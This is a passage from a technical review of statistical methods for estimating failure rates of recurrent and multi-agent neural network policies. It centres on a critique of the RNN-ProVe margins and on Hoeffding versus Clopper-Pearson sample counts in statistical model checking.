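*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) uses regions of this kind for games in which one agent has partial information and its opponent knows everything. The method was applied to a vehicle that meets a pedestrian and to a pursuit game. Assuming a fully informed opponent is the cautious choice for safety. It also simplifies the calculation, because two partly informed agents would each have to reason about what the other believes.

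These games contain no recurrent networks. Their neural networks only classify, and the solver computes the belief that serves as the partly informed agent's memory. A recurrent policy could be included by extracting a controller from it and using the controller's memory nodes as the agent's states. The result would then hold for the extracted controller, and only for states where the perception network's classification matches the one in the model.

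## Estimating how often a policy fails by sampling feasible histories

Sampling methods estimate how often a policy fails, with a margin of error and a confidence level. They need only simulator runs, or hidden states recorded from those runs, so they can be used on a team of agents with cameras even if nobody can write down equations for what the cameras see. A low estimate does not prove that failures are impossible.

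### A rate instead of a verdict

A policy's failure rate distinguishes rare failures from common ones, which a yes/no verdict does not. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* proposes estimating a similar rate for feed-forward networks, the share of inputs that violate the property. The method requires choosing an input distribution, but it can handle larger networks than formal verification can.

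Separate estimates for each situation also show where a policy is weak. In a 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues suggest using these estimates to collect more training data in the risky states or to build a safeguard that keeps the agent out of them.

A recurrent policy's estimated failure rate is misleading if it includes hidden states that no history produces. Suppose the toy network has a second unit that stores the previous output, and it triggers an emergency stop when the output rises by more than 2 in one step. After two steps, interval bounds give a box with the previous output h_1 in [0, 3] and the current output h_2 in [0, 6]. The stop triggers in 42% of the box's area. But the output can't rise by more than 3 in one step, so a quarter of the box is infeasible. The stop triggers in only 22% of the feasible area.

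Computing such a share exactly is #P-hard, so Marzari and Marchesini estimate it with a method they call RNN-ProVe.

### How RNN-ProVe works

RNN-ProVe replaces the unknown feasible set with a classifier:

1. While the agent trains, RNN-ProVe records pairs of environment state and hidden state.
2. It trains a small feed-forward network on these pairs to predict whether the agent could have a given hidden state in a given environment state.
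3. For an environment state of interest, it draws random hidden states from the whole box of possible values and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It feeds each accepted hidden state to the policy, together with the observation for that environment state. The estimated failure rate is the share of accepted hidden states that lead to the undesired action.

In the toy example, a perfect classifier would reject every point with h_2 > h_1 + 3, and the estimate would approach 22%.

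The classifier can learn only from what the agent explored. If training never produced a dangerous but possible history, the classifier may reject the hidden state it leads to, and the estimate will be too low. The final network may also be unable to produce hidden states recorded early in training, because its weights have changed since then. Replaying the recorded observations and actions through the final network would fix this. The classifier also needs examples of infeasible hidden states, and Marzari and Marchesini don't explain how they obtained them.

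### How many samples it takes

The guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. For n samples that each count as 0 or 1, with true rate p and observed share p̂, it gives

```
Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)
```

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more below δ, it is enough to take

```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
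```

samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network. Halving the margin ε takes four times as many samples, while a smaller δ adds comparatively few.

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a total margin of 5 percentage points and 99.9% confidence. Their classifier is wrong on 1% of held-out examples, which uses up one point. They divide the other four equally between the uncertainty about that 1% and the sampling error in the failure rate. Each part then has a margin of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.0005, so

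```
n ≥ ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = 8.294 / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368
```

The method therefore needs 10,368 validation examples for the classifier and 10,368 accepted hidden states. (The paper gives 10,362, but the formula printed beside it uses ln(2000), which would give 9,502.) If the classifier accepts one in eight candidates, RNN-ProVe has to draw about 83,000 candidates.

### Navigation and box pushing

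In the navigation task, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and the agent sees only the cells next to it. The undesired action is moving into an obstacle. In the BoxPushing task, two agents have to push a large box at the same time, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The undesired behaviour is failing to push when in front of the box.

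Marzari and Marchesini verified ten trained GRU policies per task. As a baseline, they adapted the linear-bound method of Ko and colleagues to compute the exact unsafe volume within the region the classifier accepts. They also ran plain Monte Carlo sampling, which tests random hidden states without a classifier. The table shows results for a million samples, with margins in percentage points at 99% confidence.

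| Task | GRU units | No classifier | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Published margin | Baseline time | RNN-ProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.43% | 1.42% | 1.0 | 216 s | 0.027 s |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 13.37% | 1.05 | 1,051 s | 0.021 s |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | none | 0.79% | 2.61 | over 45 min | 0.022 s |
| BoxPushing, 10×10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18% | 1.76 | – | 0.018 s |
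| BoxPushing, 20×20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73% | 2.12 | – | 0.048 s |

Without the classifier, the estimated failure rate on the smallest grid is about 17 times too high. The baseline took 17.5 minutes on the 8×8 grid and reached its time limit on the 16×16 grid, while RNN-ProVe took milliseconds on each. That time can't include training the classifier, since plain Monte Carlo sampling took about as long.

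On the 8×8 grid, Marzari and Marchesini also mapped the failure rate in each cell. Judged by average reward, the usual measure, the policies had trained well, but they were sensitive to history in some cells near obstacles.

In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so these results are compatible with a failure rate of zero. The result for the 16×16 grid is also compatible with a failure rate of 3.4%.

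### Whether the guarantee holds

The theorem applies to the share of the whole box that is both feasible and unsafe, but the experiments report the unsafe share of the accepted hidden states. In the toy example, these shares are 17% and 22%. The difference is much larger on the 8×8 grid, where the classifier accepted only 11% of the samples. The published figure there is 13.37%, but about 1.5% of all samples were both accepted and unsafe. The published figure therefore cannot be within 1.05 points of the share in the theorem unless the classifier wrongly rejected many unsafe hidden states.

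The unsafe share of the accepted hidden states is more useful than the theorem's share, but it needs a wider margin. If the classifier misjudges a fraction e of the box, the theorem's share changes by at most e, while the unsafe share of accepted states can change by as much as e divided by the acceptance rate. The paper's proof applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the change in the theorem's share, although the validation set measures only how often the classifier is wrong.

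On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the held-out examples and accepted 12.7% of the random samples. If its error rate on the random samples was the same, and every error was a wrong acceptance, then 1.64/12.7, or about 13%, of the accepted hidden states were infeasible. If every error was instead a wrong rejection of an unsafe hidden state, the true failure rate was about 12% rather than 0.79%. Neither extreme is likely, but the published margin of 2.61 points doesn't rule them out.

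The last column of the next table corrects for this by dividing the classifier's part of the margin by the acceptance rate. The sampling part is unchanged.

| Navigation grid | Estimate | Published margin | Recalculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.42% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 8×8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 16×16 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 17.2 |

Both margins are probably still too small. The published values match the formula only if the classifier's validation set had as many samples as were accepted, about 127,000 on the 16×16 grid. But drawing ten times as many hidden states does not enlarge the validation set, so it should not reduce the classifier's part of the margin.

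A classifier's accuracy on held-out recordings may also not apply to random points in the box. Suppose the classifier accepts every feasible hidden state and 1% of the infeasible ones. On a validation set that is half feasible and half infeasible, its accuracy is 99.5%. But if only 1% of the box is feasible, about half of the hidden states it accepts there are infeasible.

This problem should get worse as the number of hidden units grows. If feasible values filled 80% of each unit's range independently, they would fill 41% of the box for 4 units but only 0.08% for 32 units. Yet for BoxPushing with 32 units, the published count is 32,413 accepted hidden states for 100,000 samples. Either the feasible region is unusually large, the sampling covered less than the full box, or the classifier accepts regions far from its training data.

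The BoxPushing counts are also inconsistent with each other. Ten times as many samples should produce about ten times as many accepted hidden states, as they do in navigation, but here they produce only twice as many.

The strongest evidence for the classifier comes from the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible hidden states exactly. The baseline found a failure rate of 1.44% using these exact states, compared with 1.43% using the classifier. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline and RNN-ProVe used the same classifier, so their agreement confirms the sampling but not the classifier. Three classifiers with different random initialisations gave nearly the same results, but all three could have learned the same mistakes because they were trained on the same kind of data.

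Measuring feasible hidden states by volume has another problem. RNN-ProVe is limited to environments with finitely many states, actions and observations. If runs also have a maximum length, there are finitely many histories and so finitely many feasible hidden states, which have zero total volume. A classifier that accepts 12.7% of a continuous box must then also accept nearby points that no history produces.

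Volume also doesn't measure how often a hidden state occurs. The toy network's emergency stop triggers in 22% of the feasible area, but if the second input exceeds 2 only once in a thousand runs, the stop triggers at that step in 0.1% of runs. Marzari and Marchesini interpret their percentages as the likelihood of failure when the agent reaches a state after an arbitrary feasible history, which is not the same as the failure rate in use.

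### The worst agent and the team

For a team, RNN-ProVe reports the failure rate of the worst agent, which can understate how often the team fails. On the larger BoxPushing grid, the worst agent's rate is 1.73%, so the probability that at least one of the two agents fails is between 1.73% and 3.46%, ignoring sampling error.

The team can also fail when neither agent does. Suppose each agent pushes whenever it stands in front of the box, but the two are never there at the same time. The box then never moves, even though both agents have a failure rate of zero.

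Marzari and Marchesini define the BoxPushing task as one separate query per agent. A single-agent verifier could therefore answer the queries one after the other, although they write that existing methods cannot be applied directly because those methods aren't designed for cooperative teams. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists as an open question when such separate checks are enough for team safety.

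### Simulating complete runs

Statistical model checking runs the policy and the environment together many times, without the classifier, and counts the runs that violate the requirement. Every hidden state is feasible because the network computes it from observations that the simulator produced.

Hoeffding's inequality applies here too, with whole runs as the samples. For example, 10,368 independent runs give the failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 99.95% confidence, regardless of the number of agents, hidden units or pixels. If the simulation includes the whole team, it also detects when the agents never meet at the box.

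Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, let a neural network choose the actions in a formal model of the task and treat the network as a black box. Their test case is Racetrack, where a vehicle must reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake may fail. Some networks were highly unsafe, although the standard measures of learning did not reveal this. Their definitions allow policies that depend on the whole history, so the method can also cover recurrent networks. They note that simulation needs only constant memory, whereas the approach of Carr and colleagues builds the full Markov chain.

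*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that this method requires a formal, executable model of the task. This requirement comes from the tool, which reads models written in the JANI language. The statistical calculation needs only a simulator that can produce independent runs.

Statistical model checking estimates how often a run fails from the usual starting states, while RNN-ProVe examines one chosen state, which may be one that the agent rarely reaches. Simulation can also examine a chosen state by keeping only the runs that reach it. If one run in a thousand does so, collecting 10,368 visits takes about 10.4 million runs. Running that many simulations is practical for a small grid but not for a slow robotics simulator.

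Vengertsev and Sherman sampled runs of next-character networks. They found that checking properties of single states required exploring only a small part of the network's behaviour, but checking properties over time required up to 20% of all computations. This percentage cannot be a general rule, because the number of runs needed under Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how many runs are possible.

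### Rare failures and early stopping

Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient for rare failures. Estimating a rate to within 0.001 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 26 billion samples. To show only that the rate is below 0.001% at the same confidence, about 460,000 runs are enough if none of them fails, by the same calculation as for learned automata. But if the policy's true rate is 0.0005%, at least one of those runs would probably fail, and the test would be inconclusive.

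Better formulas can reduce the number of runs needed. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares Hoeffding's bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 runs and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701. The difference is larger for failure rates near zero. On the 16×16 navigation grid, Clopper-Pearson would reduce the sampling part of RNN-ProVe's margin from about 0.5 to 0.07 percentage points, but it would not correct the classifier's errors.

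Many tools use formulas that are wrong more often than stated. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools used a provably sound method for estimating a probability to a chosen precision. A common mistake is to compute a new confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. A 95% interval is valid when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Stopping based on the interval's width makes it more likely that sampling ends when the data happen to be misleading.

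*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) solves this with confidence intervals that are simultaneously valid at all times, so the user can stop sampling whenever they like. The tool estimates the best achievable success rate in environments with unknown transition probabilities, and on average it needs one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

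Each run can also take a long time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a simulation of many agents, one of which uses a large language model. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. The analysis used MultiVeStA, which Budde and colleagues list among the tools with an unsound stopping rule. Hoeffding's bound would require 738 runs for the same precision, which would take almost four days. A method that accounts for the low variation between runs could need far fewer.

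### Training until the test passes

Some recent methods use statistical model checking during training. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a controller on simulated scenarios and then test it on new ones. If it fails in any of them, they add the failed scenarios to the training set and repeat. The final certificate gives 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios. The controller fails if it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward.

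They also applied the safety part of this test to 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, and 19 failed. Their own controller for a humanoid robot passed. Its certificate allows it to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although they describe it as guaranteed never to fall.

Repeated testing gives bad controllers several chances to pass by luck, and the published algorithm uses the same confidence level each time. This probably matters little, because each certificate required well over 1,000 runs in a row without a failure. A controller that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 runs, so its chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts would still be below 1%. These controllers are feed-forward networks, but the same test would work for recurrent ones because it depends only on the resulting runs.

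All these guarantees depend on the simulator. *RECREG* (2026) describes a safeguard that estimates the risk of an action before the agent takes it, using a model of the environment learned from data. If the safeguard samples runs from this model, it needs at least 2·ln(2/δ)/ε² of them, four times the usual number, to keep the sampling error within ε/2. The other ε/2 allows for the difference between the learned model and the real environment.

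Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, gradually enlarge the region of starting states in which a controller passes the statistical test. For a cart with a pole and a quadrotor drone, the final regions were 6 and 224 times as large as those that control theory could certify. The comparison favours the statistical method because it allows a small share of failures, while a control-theoretic certificate allows none within its modelling assumptions. The controllers also outperformed the alternatives on physical machines under strong disturbances. These tests are separate evidence, since the statistical certificate covers only the starting states and disturbances in the simulation.
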